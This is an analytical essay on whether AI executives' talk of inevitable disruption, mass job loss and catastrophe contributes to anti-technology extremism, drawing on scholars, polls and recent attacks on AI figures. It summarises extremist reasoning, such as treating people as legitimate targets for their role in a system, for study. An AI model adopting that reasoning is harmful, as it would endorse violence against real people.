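# Does "AI evangelism" feed anti-technology extremism?

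## What the experts said, and what anti-technology extremism is

Anti-technology extremism is the belief that people must destroy or stop technology, by violence if necessary. It is much older than today's artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known person to act on it, the American mathematician Ted Kaczynski, began his bombing campaign in 1978. People who oppose AI peacefully, however angrily, are not extremists in this sense. They may protest, sue, vote or object to a building permit.

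Only a few scholars followed anti-technology extremism until two incidents within a week in April 2026. Someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre (a large building housing the computers that AI runs on), and a man allegedly attacked the home of Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI. One explanation in the newspapers that summer was that the AI industry's own sales talk is partly to blame.

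### The panel of 27 July 2026

The explanation came from an online panel that the Program on Extremism, a research centre at George Washington University, held on 27 July 2026. One speaker, Mauro Lubrano, lectures in international relations at the University of Bath and wrote *Stop the Machines*, the first book-length academic study of anti-technology extremism. The other, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, is an associate professor at the Royal Military College of Canada who studies how terrorists adopt new methods. Jordyn Abrams, a research fellow at the centre, moderated.

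The National, a newspaper based in Abu Dhabi, covered the event, and the organisers listed its article on their website as *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026). Although the title refers to "experts", only Veilleux-Lepage uses the phrase "AI evangelism". To explain why some people come to feel isolated and see no recourse but violence, he pointed to the prospect of mass unemployment and the language of technology executives. "It comes from the AI evangelism," he said, meaning the people who promote AI as "so transformative that it's going to change everything". He argued that businessmen who describe AI as both inevitable and disruptive can create desperation in those who are most open to extremism. He also told the industry that it was "inflaming" grievances, which suggests that its language worsens an existing fear of job loss rather than causing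 it.

In the article, Lubrano mainly discusses Kaczynski and the right of people harmed by progress to have a say in it. He neither endorses nor disputes the point about executives.

The organisers' write-up, the Program on Extremism's *Understanding Anti-Technology Extremism* (2026), does not contain the words "AI evangelism". According to it, Veilleux-Lepage described nine grievances in three clusters: economic grievances such as lost jobs and concentrated wealth, grievances about state and institutional power such as the use of AI by armies and police, and social or personal grievances ranging from loneliness to direct injury. He said two mechanisms push such grievances towards violence. The first is the accountability gap: when harm is done through AI systems and no identifiable person made the harmful decision, anger moves to whoever is visible. The second is the tempo problem: AI spreads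 faster than people and institutions can adapt or offer redress.

This matches *Beyond Misuse* (2026), which he had published in April in CTC Sentinel, the journal of the counterterrorism centre at the US military academy at West Point. Its argument also rests on the accountability gap and the tempo problem. He quotes executives who predict huge job losses, and he considers it peculiar to the present that the builders of a technology are forecasting the damage themselves. But he uses the quotations mainly to show how the public has come to understand AI, and doesn't present the executives' talk as a separate mechanism. The phrase in the headline therefore looks like a passing remark that might be right but that he hasn't developed in print as he has his other two ideas.

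Both speakers spent a good deal of time clarifying that they were not condemning all opposition to technology. Lubrano said that the grievances are often real, and that listening to people's concerns instead of dismissing them could reduce extremism. Veilleux-Lepage distinguished violence from other opposition. He argued that if officials treat all opposition as a security threat, they close off political debate and confirm what extremists already say about surveillance. He also complained that technology executives too often regard regulation as a concession to extremists, and he defended New York's temporary halt to data centre construction. His criticism in the headline was of people who sell AI, although someone who read only the headline might think he meant people who criticise it.

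### Three strains and one "mega-machine"

The usual academic account of anti-technology extremism is Lubrano's. In *Stop the Machines*, a short article with the same title as his book, Lubrano (2025) argues that people have feared technology for three reasons since the Industrial Revolution. They have feared for their livelihoods (which he calls material security), for their sense of who they are and their ties to each other and to nature (ontological security), and for the survival of humanity (existential security). The extremists he studies have the third fear. They have given up on regulating or reforming technology and want to get rid of it.

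He does not describe a single movement. He describes a current that runs through three political milieus which otherwise have little in common:

- **Insurrectionary anarchists** favour immediate, illegal attacks by small groups. They think that a "techno-elite" is using technology to build a "prison society" of surveillance and control, though they also think that the system has escaped anyone's control, the elite's included. They mostly attack property and tend to avoid killing.
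- **Eco-extremists** see technology as the cosmic enemy of wild nature. They don't expect to win or to build a better world, and what they want is revenge, including on ordinary "hypercivilised" people. They advocate indiscriminate violence.
- **Eco-fascists** believe that technology has cut the bond between a people, which they define by race, and its land. They bring with them the far right's readiness for mass killing.

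Lubrano finds four features that these groups share. The most important is the view of technology as a "mega-machine", a single system that includes phones, power lines, laboratories and social media companies, as well as the people who run it and the ideas that justify it. Someone who accepts this view sees no point in banning a bad technology and keeping a good one, because each part supports the others. They also see no clear line between damaging a machine and hurting a person, since the person is part of the system too.

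The mega-machine picture also helps explain the recent attention to AI. Lubrano (2026) points out in *A Silent Escalation* that extremists do not regard all technologies as equally harmful. AI makes an unusually good symbol of the whole system because it affects livelihoods, identity and survival at once.

Anti-technology extremism is also apocalyptic and accelerationist. The extremists are sure that things will get worse and that a great collapse or conflict is close, and they try to bring the collapse forward. They fight without leaders, alone or in small cells.

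In the 2025 article, the remaining feature is a commitment to preserving nature and humanity, but in the organisers' summary of the 2026 panel, it is the belief that technology threatens the existence of humanity and the planet. The newer wording is easier to satisfy, because someone who fears that AI will kill everybody could meet it without caring about wild nature or small communities.

HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* classifies the field differently, replacing the eco-extremists with a broader category of "eco-radicals" that includes the Animal Liberation Front and the Earth Liberation Front. By HSToday's count, members of those two groups carried out at least 189 arson and vandalism attacks over three decades and killed nobody. Whether those attacks are included greatly affects how common and how deadly anti-technology violence appears. In *War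 Against Technology*, a review of recent attacks, Lubrano (2026) admits that there is still no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks and that existing databases often file them under "left-wing" or "environmentalist".

A harder problem is that the definition may not fit the people who have recently made the news. Lubrano accepts that the Altman and Indianapolis cases show anti-technology violence by individuals with no ties to a particular ideology or network. Veilleux-Lepage expects grievances about AI to turn up across the political spectrum and among people with no political affiliation. The moderator, Abrams, argues in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (2026) that AI is producing a distinct worldview, whereas hostility to technology used to be attached to other ideologies.

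If Abrams is right, the mega-machine may not matter much to the newer cases. Someone who wants to stop AI because he thinks it will end the human race, or to stop a data centre because of the local water supply, may have no objection to electricity or antibiotics. If he turned to violence, he would be an anti-technology extremist in the loose sense, but he would not share most of the beliefs of Lubrano's anarchists and eco-fascists. There may also be no common worldview yet. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cautions that the two April incidents do not by themselves establish a unified movement.

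### From the Luddites to Kaczynski and after

Histories of anti-technology extremism nearly always begin with the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines from 1811 and destroyed almost 1,000 knitting frames in the first three months. Veilleux-Lepage follows recent historians in treating them as skilled workers who were losing their living and had nowhere to take their complaint. He notes that the violence seems to have receded where regulation and welfare eventually arrived, though historians contest this. The Luddites are an odd precedent for anti-technology extremism because they objected to particular machines on particular terms. In Lubrano's scheme they feared for their material security, while the extremists want to abolish the whole system. The Luddites fit Veilleux-Lepage's argument about unanswered harm better than they fit Lubrano's definition.

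Kaczynski fits the definition almost perfectly. Between 1978 and 1995, his bombs killed three people and injured 23. In September 1995, The Washington Post and The New York Times jointly published his 35,000-word manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*. Police arrested him the next year. In *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, Fleming (2024) went through Kaczynski's journals, drafts and letters to find out what he believed.

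Kaczynski's core claim was psychological. He thought people need goals that take real effort, and need to reach them reasonably often, which he called "the power process". In his view, hunting and gathering provided this, but industrial society makes survival so easy that people turn to substitutes such as sport, research or political activism. He believed so many people feel depressed and purposeless because these substitutes do not satisfy them.

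Kaczynski took these ideas from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul and from popular science, and hardly at all from environmentalists. Fleming notes that Kaczynski conceded a rational plan might one day solve the world's environmental problems. He would still have wanted to destroy the technological system, because a managed planet leaves no room for freedom as he understood it. Fleming's evidence also counts against calling him an anarchist, as HSToday's history tends to do. Kaczynski had read almost none of the anarchist thinkers when he adopted the label, and he later called it "a big, big mistake". He also wrote an essay against eco-fascism.

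Despite this, both anarchists and fascists have used Kaczynski. ICCT's *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* (2022) records that Anders Breivik, who carried out the 2011 attacks in Norway, copied passages from Kaczynski's manifesto into his own, and that the man who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo in 2022 also quoted Kaczynski. At the July panel, Lubrano compared Kaczynski's place in the movement to Marx's in communism. He said Kaczynski is more popular now than during his campaign, partly because young people share quotations online without knowing much about the crimes.

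Veilleux-Lepage thinks that what survives is a way of reasoning and not the doctrine about the power process. He named three ideas:

1. Harm that comes from a system justifies political action even if nobody intended it.
2. A person is a legitimate target because of the role he plays in keeping the system going, whatever he has done personally.
3. Only revolution can fix the problem, because reform cannot.

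A person could hold all three ideas without having read Kaczynski, so his influence is difficult to prove in any given case. They could also apply the ideas to an industry that has nothing to do with computers. The idea that reform is useless matters most for policy, because a new law might satisfy someone who merely has a grievance about AI but would not satisfy a convinced follower of Kaczynski.

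The clearest heirs were the Individualists Tending to the Wild (ITS, from their Spanish initials), an eco-extremist group that appeared in Mexico in 2011 and sent bombs to nanotechnology researchers. *Nanotechnology* (Phillips, 2012), a report for Nature, described an explosion that injured two academics. ITS claimed responsibility the next day in a 5,500-word attack on nanotechnology, and police found a charred copy of a similar text in the debris.

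The group's later record is harder to establish because it often claimed crimes that other people committed. Lubrano credits it with killing a nanotechnology scientist in 2011. Veilleux-Lepage refers more cautiously to a "claimed" lethal attack on a biotechnology researcher. ITS claimed only one researcher's murder that year, and Mexican authorities attributed it to an unrelated criminal gang. Even Kaczynski repudiated the group in 2012.

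### Approving of violence and committing it

A young person who shares a Kaczynski quotation has, at most, adopted an opinion. Psychologists who study terrorism distinguish opinion from action. In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) represent them as two separate pyramids, one for opinion and one for action.

The opinion pyramid has people who don't care about a cause at the bottom. Above them are those who sympathise with it, then those who think violence for it is justified, and at the top those who feel a personal duty to commit that violence. The action pyramid starts with people who do nothing and rises through legal activism and illegal acts to attacks on civilians. In earlier models, such as Fathali Moghaddam's 2005 "staircase to terrorism", a person climbs one floor at a time from a sense of injustice to murder. In the two-pyramids model, people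 can skip levels and come back down, and a high position in one pyramid does not imply a high position in the other.

The numbers behind this come from research on jihadism. In polls, at least five percent of Muslims in the United States and Britain, or about 50,000 adults in each country, said that suicide bombing in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified. The number who did anything violent was perhaps in the hundreds. McCauley and Moskalenko's rule of thumb is that 99 percent of people with radical ideas never act on them. That figure can't be applied directly to AI, where attacks are too few and too badly recorded to support a ratio, but a large gap between belief and action seems very likely there too.

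Many people also join in political violence without holding the ideas behind it, because they want revenge or status, or because someone they love is already involved.

Lone attackers are a difficult case because no group draws them in and their opinions seem to lead directly to their actions. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest two types. The "disconnected-disordered" attacker has a grievance, few friends and often depression, and they give Kaczynski as their example. The "caring-compelled" attacker is normal and well connected but feels so much sympathy for victims of injustice that he comes to think he must act. They admit that this second type is a real challenge to their model.

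Fleming would probably say that the diagnosis of Kaczynski is incomplete. Psychology may help explain why he became violent, but we need his ideas to explain why he targeted scientists and executives and left alone the people he had personal grudges against. Similarly, what executives and critics say about AI might influence whom an angry person blames, even if it does not make otherwise peaceful people violent.

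Opinion may also matter indirectly. In *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2026) ask for more research on what people believe the public thinks, because someone who thinks violence is widely approved of may feel permitted to commit it.

All this is a problem for any theory that starts from a widespread feeling. In *Beyond Misuse*, Veilleux-Lepage raises this objection to his own argument and calls it the base-rate challenge: hundreds of millions of people live with the anxieties he describes, but fewer than a handful of alleged attackers had acted on them by the time he wrote. He answers that grievance is necessary for the violence but not sufficient, and that ordinary processes of radicalisation lead a few aggrieved people to act. That is a reasonable reply, although "necessary" may be too strong if people also turn to violence for status or company.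 The objection applies even more strongly to the remark about AI evangelism, because nearly everyone has heard an executive say that AI will change everything.

### The competing explanations

There are at least four accounts of why some people turn to violence against AI, and they overlap.

One explanation, given in the headline, is that inevitability talk feeds extremism. This means statements that AI will arrive and spread whatever the public wants, and people who believe them may conclude that politics is pointless. Another explanation is that extremism is fed by catastrophe warnings, or statements that AI may kill or disempower humanity. Abrams worries that such warnings, including those from technology leaders, create a sense of urgency that slow democratic procedures make worse. In the explanation Veilleux-Lepage has actually developed, the main cause is unanswered harm, and talk of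 any kind is secondary to lost jobs, injuries and the lack of anyone to hold responsible.

Lubrano's work suggests that part of the explanation predates AI evangelism. He describes the attack on Altman's home as one more step in a quiet, years-long escalation. According to Combs's *Anti-tech extremism* in The National, Lubrano was already warning in August 2025 that job losses from AI might encourage anarchists and eco-extremists who had wanted to bring the system down long before ChatGPT.

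Some of the disagreement is about facts that can be checked. Did attacks become more common as AI spread, or were they already increasing? Do the people accused of them talk about extinction, jobs, water or the arrogance of executives? Does hearing alarming claims about AI make people more willing to approve of violence, and does that approval ever lead to action? Other questions are about remedies. Executives could help by speaking differently if the talk is the problem, but if the problem is the harm itself, softer language would do little, and people who have already lost their jobs might well see it as one more attempt to manage them.

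The effect of promoting AI will be especially hard to separate from the effect of warning about it, because the same people often do both. Altman, whose company sells AI, also told a US Senate subcommittee that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

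## The view that promoting AI as unstoppable creates desperation

Veilleux-Lepage's remark about AI evangelism takes up only a few sentences in The National, so readers have to fill in the argument to test it. He made a similar point to the Guardian, saying that chief executives do the radicalisers' work for them. Someone who recruits for a violent cause usually has to convince people that a harm is real, that it is close and that somebody is responsible for it. The people who run AI companies have said much of this themselves, which may be what Veilleux-Lepage means.

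Spelled out, the argument has four steps, and each depends on something that might be false:

1. Industry leaders say that AI will change everything, soon and whatever anyone wants. They must really say this, and people must hear it and believe it.
2. Listeners expect to lose their work or their standing. They must think that "everything" includes their own lives, and that the change will be bad for them.
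3. They see no way to object. They must think that voting, suing or striking would achieve nothing, and they must think so partly because of what executives said, not only because they tried and failed.
4. A few conclude that only violence is left. They must think that violence can achieve something politics can't, or else want to hurt someone for its own sake.

If nothing can stop AI, violence can't stop it either, so someone who fully believed the executives would be more likely to give up or learn to use AI. To turn from despair to violence, a person has to accept only part of their message, believing that voters and regulators can't stop AI but that he can, or he has to want revenge, like the eco-extremists Lubrano describes, who never expected to win. In both cases he needs something the executives did not give him, such as the idea, which Veilleux-Lepage traces to Kaczynski, that reform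 is useless and only revolution works.

### Benefit, inevitability and lost jobs

The phrase "AI evangelism" covers at least three messages: executives promise benefits, forecast mass job loss, and present AI as inevitable. Altman was promising benefits when he looked forward to intelligence "too cheap to meter" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*). In *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, a New York Times essay, the journalist Jasmine Sun (2026) quotes an unusually pure example of the inevitability message. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, wrote that "the only real choice is whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to do it.

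Veilleux-Lepage's example, that AI will "change everything", could be any of these. A cancer researcher might take it as a promise, while a copywriter might think she is about to lose her job.

His argument depends mainly on the combination of the job-loss forecast and claims that AI is unstoppable. The forecast alone is a warning that people can act on. Someone who hears that half of junior office jobs may disappear, and that the government could prevent this or compensate for it, has a reason to vote or join a union.

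Sun's account of conversations in China suggests that people can think a technology is unstoppable without becoming desperate, provided they expect to share in the gains. In a June 2026 interview with the political scientist Rory Truex for *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, she described people who treated technological progress as a given but weren't desperate about it. They mostly saw no reason to resist, since technology has brought them economic gains in recent memory, and they wanted to know how to use AI to get ahead at work. China is an imperfect test because, as Sun also said, it has little culture of protest and a worker who refuses to use AI can easily be replaced.

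The argument depends least on the promised benefits of AI, but these promises can add to the desperation if listeners think somebody else will get the benefits. In an interview for the Bankless podcast, *AI Populism* (2026), Sun complained that executives describe a utopia decades away and then quickly mention some "transitional friction" first. Today's illustrators and young programmers understand that this phrase refers to them.

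### What the executives have said

Executives sometimes forecast job losses and call AI unstoppable in the same conversation, but their full remarks are more qualified than the lines people remember.

*Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 28 May 2025), an interview with Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, comes closest to presenting the whole argument in one place. Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. He imagined a world in which cancer is cured and the economy grows by 10 percent a year, but a fifth of people have no work. He also said, "You can't just step in front of the train and stop it."

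But he immediately added that people could still steer the train. He suggested that governments might take perhaps 3 percent of what AI companies earn each time someone uses a model, and redistribute it. The journalists themselves wrote some of the most fatalistic sentences in the article. They said none of the proposed solutions would change the basic picture, because market forces would keep pushing AI forward and China would race ahead even if the United States slowed down.

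Amodei's position has since shifted several times. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* that Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI is a "general labor substitute for humans" and might create a lasting underclass. He sounded milder in May, but in June he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". That phrase both forecasts job loss and presents it as inevitable. He again asked governments to respond, this time with wage insurance and a universal basic income.

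Altman's best-known line on jobs comes from a Federal Reserve conference on 22 July 2025, where he said of customer service, "Some areas, again, I think are just like totally, totally gone." Tom's Guide's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns AI will wipe entire job categories* quotes him at greater length, predicting that whole classes of jobs will vanish, that entirely new ones will appear, and that this will look "somewhat like most of history". PC Gamer's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman thinks some jobs will be 'totally, totally gone'* reports that he had also told the audience that nobody knows what happens next. Apart from the "totally gone" line, it was a fairly conventional speech about technological change.

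The same is true of another much-quoted remark, from an interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In a16z's transcript, *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, Altman says, "I expect some really bad stuff to happen because of the technology." He was answering a question about safety, not jobs, and added that earlier technologies had also done harm and that society would develop guardrails. A little earlier he had said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, "will come", but that the world would change less than people imagine. He was describing AGI as inevitable, but he meant to reassure. The headline of Çıtak (2025), *Sam Altman*, published on 24 October 2025, used another phrase from the same answer, "strange or scary moments".

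In a 2021 blog post that Sun quotes, Altman predicted "unstoppable" AI systems that would do almost any job within decades. He also wrote that most people would end up worse off unless public policy adapted, and proposed taxing land and the shares of AI companies.

The newest statements are about speed. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he expected AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Earlier in the year he had said three to five. The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 reports in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) that he told an audience at Stanford's business school that AI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. In the October interview he also warned against legislating before people understand the technology, arguing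 that the wrong regulation is worse than none.

A frightened listener could easily conclude from those remarks that an upheaval is two years away and that the man in charge doesn't want a law about it. Hassabis would object that he was talking mostly about scientific discovery and medicine, and that he thinks people will feel the benefits first in their health. He also said it isn't enough to discuss the risks without proposing solutions. He made these remarks after the attacks of April 2026, so they can't explain the attacks, but they do show that executives were still talking this way.

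The argument's premise about what AI leaders say is roughly right for Amodei, but it is right for the others only if you leave out half of what they said. That may not matter much in practice, because many people hear only the memorable half.

### How the message travels

Executives seldom address these remarks to the people who might become desperate. Sun points out in *AI populism's warning shots* (jasmi.news, 2026) that companies developed this way of talking for investors and recruits. It then reached everyone else, sometimes through opponents of AI. One of Senator Bernie Sanders's viral videos against AI consists largely of clips of executives talking. Sun told Bankless that such forecasts make fears about AI more credible, because the people building it seem to confirm that it will hurt people.

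Nathalie Maréchal argues that the idea of AI as the most transformative technology ever, "to which we can only adapt", began in a small circle of believers and is now treated as settled fact in mainstream discussion (*What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Tech Policy Press, 17 September 2026). She cites Elon Musk's prediction at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that AI would be smarter than all of humanity combined within five years. She thinks the more bizarre beliefs behind such predictions, such as uploading human minds to computers, escape scrutiny because respectable people are too embarrassed to discuss them.

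Maréchal writes about who holds power and does not claim that describing AI as inevitable causes violence. If she is right, her argument supports Veilleux-Lepage's in one way, because people could absorb the idea from news reports, politicians or employers without ever listening to a chief executive. But it also worsens the base-rate problem for his argument, because even more people would have absorbed the idea.

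A good deal of evidence also counts against the idea that people have accepted AI as inevitable. Residents fill town halls to oppose data centres, and New York has imposed a data centre moratorium. In polling that Sun described to Bankless, AI ranked only 29th out of 39 issues for American voters in February 2026, but its importance was rising faster than that of any other issue. She also said that a political committee funded by AI investors and executives ran advertisements against Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate who wanted to regulate the industry. He used the attacks in his own campaign and climbed from about third place in the polls to first or close to it. People who thought politics was useless would not act this way. Alarming talk about AI may have made a few people desperate, but it seems to have made many more politically active.

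### The permanent underclass

Sun's Times essay of 30 April 2026 describes the story that best combines job loss with inevitability. Some people in Silicon Valley believe they have little time left to make money. They expect that machines will then do all the work, owners of capital will hire machines instead of people, and everyone else will be stuck on welfare as a "permanent underclass". Young engineers in San Francisco joke about taking a job to escape it. Sun told 80,000 Hours that most people don't have that option because they can't get a job at OpenAI.

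She connects this to violence more directly than Maréchal does. People who hear that AI will create a permanent underclass will "do anything to stop it", she writes, and in extreme cases their anger can turn violent. She mentions the attacks on the homes of Altman and the Indianapolis councillor. On Bankless she described attackers much as Veilleux-Lepage does, as young, very online and nihilistic people who believe they have no other outlet. Her account is an informed guess, since she had admitted in her newsletter that she didn't know exactly what had motivated Altman's attackers.

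Sun told Truex that the essay went viral on Instagram and that two replies were especially common. One was that America already has an underclass and the readers were in it. The other was that people should get out the pitchforks and kill the executives. Angry comments aren't attacks, and people who comment on a viral post aren't a representative sample. But those who said they were already in the underclass had clearly not learned to feel hopeless from an AI company. They already had a grievance when they read the essay, which gave them someone new to be angry with.

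This fits a weaker version of the evangelism argument, in which the talk mostly directs existing anger and produces little of it. Sun's explanation of why people feel shut out also fits this version. She said ordinary people have no channel for influencing how a company trains its models. If she is right, they would still have no say even if executives stopped calling AI inevitable.

People who see the underclass story in a headline may not know that it is partly a joke, or that most economists and AI experts don't expect it to come true, as Sun notes in her essay. She called the story "a meme and a hyperbole" when she spoke to Truex.

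### Whether the forecasts are right, and who should hear them

One reply to Veilleux-Lepage is that the executives may be right. If Amodei is right, people will lose their jobs whether or not he warns them, and much of the desperation will come when they are laid off. Without the warning, it would come slightly later, and people would have less time to retrain or demand help. If he is wrong, he has frightened people needlessly, and the case against this kind of talk is much stronger.

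By mid-2026 the forecast had not come true. Lichtenberg reports on a July analysis by Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, who found no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, and it had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often hand to Anthropic's models. But McCrory found that companies were hiring fewer young people in the jobs most exposed to AI. Amodei's "one to five years" runs until 2030, so these findings are evidence against the size and speed of the change he described, but they do not refute his forecast.

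The investor Marc Andreessen thinks the forecast rests on the fallacy that there is a fixed amount of work to go round. His side's favourite example is the cash machine. People expected it to eliminate bank tellers, but the number of tellers grew for decades afterwards. Sun answered on Amodei's behalf that cheaper banking or software creates jobs only if people have to do the extra work, and that sufficiently general AI could do it instead.

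Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, told Sun that when some chief executives say they are cutting jobs because of AI, others feel they have to do the same, perhaps sooner than efficiency would justify. If so, the talk itself causes some of the harm, and workers who blame it have some reason to.

The public also has a right to know what AI companies expect. Amodei told Axios that the makers of AI have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming", and that workers are slightly better off just for having been warned. Truex suspects that companies exaggerate to raise their valuations. Sun disagrees in Amodei's case, because his forecasts make people dislike his company and because she hears the same predictions in private from people who won't repeat them in public. Some of her sources switched to optimistic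 forecasts when she began recording. If all executives did this, insiders would keep planning for mass unemployment while everyone else heard only about cures for cancer, and people would probably be no less angry when they found out.

This defence works much better for job forecasts than for claims that AI is unstoppable. A student choosing a degree can use the prediction that "half of these jobs may go", whereas "nobody can stop this" is partly a statement about what the speaker and his competitors intend to do, and they are among the few people who could do something else. An executive might honestly reply that no single company can stop AI. Sun advises that there are several ways to say a true thing, and this executive should say that his company can't stop AI alone but governments perhaps could, which gives the listener something to ask for. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, came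 close to this when Sun asked him whether AI would create a permanent underclass and he answered, "This is basically a societal choice."

Promises of benefit, by contrast, may well calm people. The pollster David Shor has found that American voters are excited about AI curing diseases, so Hassabis's talk of new medicines probably reassures some of the people whom Amodei alarms. But the economist Noah Smith, whom Precariat Musings quotes in *AI's permanent underclass problem*, jokes that the industry has offered people welfare for themselves and their descendants, along with a chance of extinction, and he calls this a bad sales pitch.

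Promises also tend to concern the long run. Sun quotes Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist, who says most economists acknowledge short-run adjustment problems but rarely note that "the short run can be a lifetime". Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, compared AI companies' promises to those of globalisation, which made the economy bigger and goods cheaper but left clear losers. Talk of abundance may not reassure people who remember that. But a promise of better medicine gives nobody a reason to attack a data centre. It is likely to cause resentment mainly when people are also told that today's workers will suffer for it, as in Amodei's picture of a world with no cancer and 20 percent unemployment.

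## The view that warnings of catastrophe are the danger

Someone who believes that AI will kill everybody might think that almost anything is allowed if it prevents the deaths. Three weeks before the July panel, its moderator, Jordyn Abrams, published a version of this worry. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) argues that catastrophe warnings may be worsening political violence against the technology industry, and that the industry's own leaders have issued many of them.

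### How a warning might lead to violence

She argues that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk, so they become more willing to support extreme measures and to take them. She also argues that the usual moral rules about how to treat other people seem not to apply in the last days. Either effect could occur without the other. A man might accept a long prison sentence because he expects to be dead in five years anyway, or he might come to think that killing is permitted.

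As evidence that such beliefs are common, Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans said they were living in the end times. But that is about 100 million adults, which weakens her argument because of the base-rate problem: a belief this common is a poor predictor of extremism. Many of these people presumably trust God to decide the outcome.

Not all of her examples of apocalyptic language fit the argument. Elon Musk's description of AI as a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization" fits. But the investor Peter Thiel lectured in 2025 about the coming of a Luddite Antichrist, and anyone who believed him would fear AI's opponents more than AI. She also lists a blog post in which Anthropic called for slower AI development so that humans don't lose control. That is a reasoned policy proposal, and it is hard to see how a company could describe the same danger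 more soberly. At the end of the article she quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a model of the "sober, fact-based" discussion she wants, so even she seems to find it hard to distinguish a warning from "doomerism".

She thinks executives must be open about the risks, and asks only that they rely on "facts and not fear".

By November Abrams was also writing about how extremists spread these ideas. Her *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), written for GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes two kinds of violent anti-technology extremism. Some extremists aim only to destroy a technology such as AI, or the industrial system. Others belong to movements that have a different main goal but have also become hostile to technology. She thinks social media posts may draw people towards either kind. Her account allows for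 recruiters who use public fear without having caused it.

### Islamic State and the accelerationists

Abrams supports her argument with two comparisons. Islamic State used a vision of the end of days to justify its brutality and to persuade followers that they had to act urgently. White-supremacist accelerationists try to hasten the collapse of the present system, and have attacked their perceived enemies and critical infrastructure.

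The comparisons hold for urgency, since someone who expects uncontrollable AI within a few years will have little patience with a parliamentary committee. They are much weaker on what believers are supposed to do. Islamic State told its followers to kill and promised them a reward. Accelerationists look forward to the collapse because they expect to build something afterwards. Both movements see violence as a way to bring the prophecy closer. People who warn about AI want their prophecy to fail, and they expect to die with everyone else if it comes true.

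History also counts against the comparison with Islamic State. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *The AI Backlash Turns Violent* (2026), groups worried about AI have warned of human extinction for more than two decades, and they responded almost entirely by doing technical research, proposing policies and founding think tanks. They formed no militant cells, and apart from the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, their belief led to very little violence in that time.

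But the article, published five days after the attack on Altman's home, adds that this might be changing. For most of those two decades few people had heard the warnings, and many who had were researchers with jobs and colleagues. A larger and more isolated audience might react differently.

### A harm that has not happened yet

In *Beyond Misuse*, Veilleux-Lepage calls the fear of human extinction "entirely prospective" and treats it separately from the other grievances he discusses, because nobody can know that AI will cause extinction in the way that a copywriter knows she has lost her job, whatever anyone tells her about AI. Whether the fear moves anyone to act depends on how credible the threat seems and whether the lawful ways of stopping it seem closed.

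Talk matters more to the fear of extinction than to concerns about lost jobs or a nearby data centre, where people can see the harm for themselves. A person who fears extinction has only arguments to go on, most of them from other people. Veilleux-Lepage accepts this and compares writing on AI safety to the academic books that Kaczynski drew on. The safety literature describes a harm, explains how it would come about, assigns responsibility and acknowledges that governments have failed to act, and the people building the systems write some of it. Kaczynski's sources were fairly obscure, but these arguments appear in Senate testimony and chief executives' speeches.

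According to Veilleux-Lepage, a reader can arrive at violence without distorting any of this, just by adding that institutions are closed and that the reader must therefore act himself. Veilleux-Lepage is thinking mainly of disillusioned AI researchers, and he knows of no case in which one has planned violence.

On extinction, then, he nearly agrees with Abrams. But here too the reader must also believe that violence would help, and the people who issue the warnings work hard to deny that.

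### What the campaigners reply

Anthony Aguirre, chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" on the day it happened, 10 April 2026, in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). In 2023 his institute had published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The letter inspired the name of PauseAI, a protest movement founded in the Netherlands. The accused man had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years before the attack.

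PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns all violence and says the suspect posted 34 messages, attended no events and held no role. Its main defence is that frightened people look for something to do. PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore makes a similar argument in Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). She is a leader of Stop AI, a more confrontational group that wants a permanent ban, and she thinks nonviolent organising now matters more because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

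The fullest reply came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author, with its president Nate Soares, of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that even if the danger is as bad as he thinks, violence could not prevent it.

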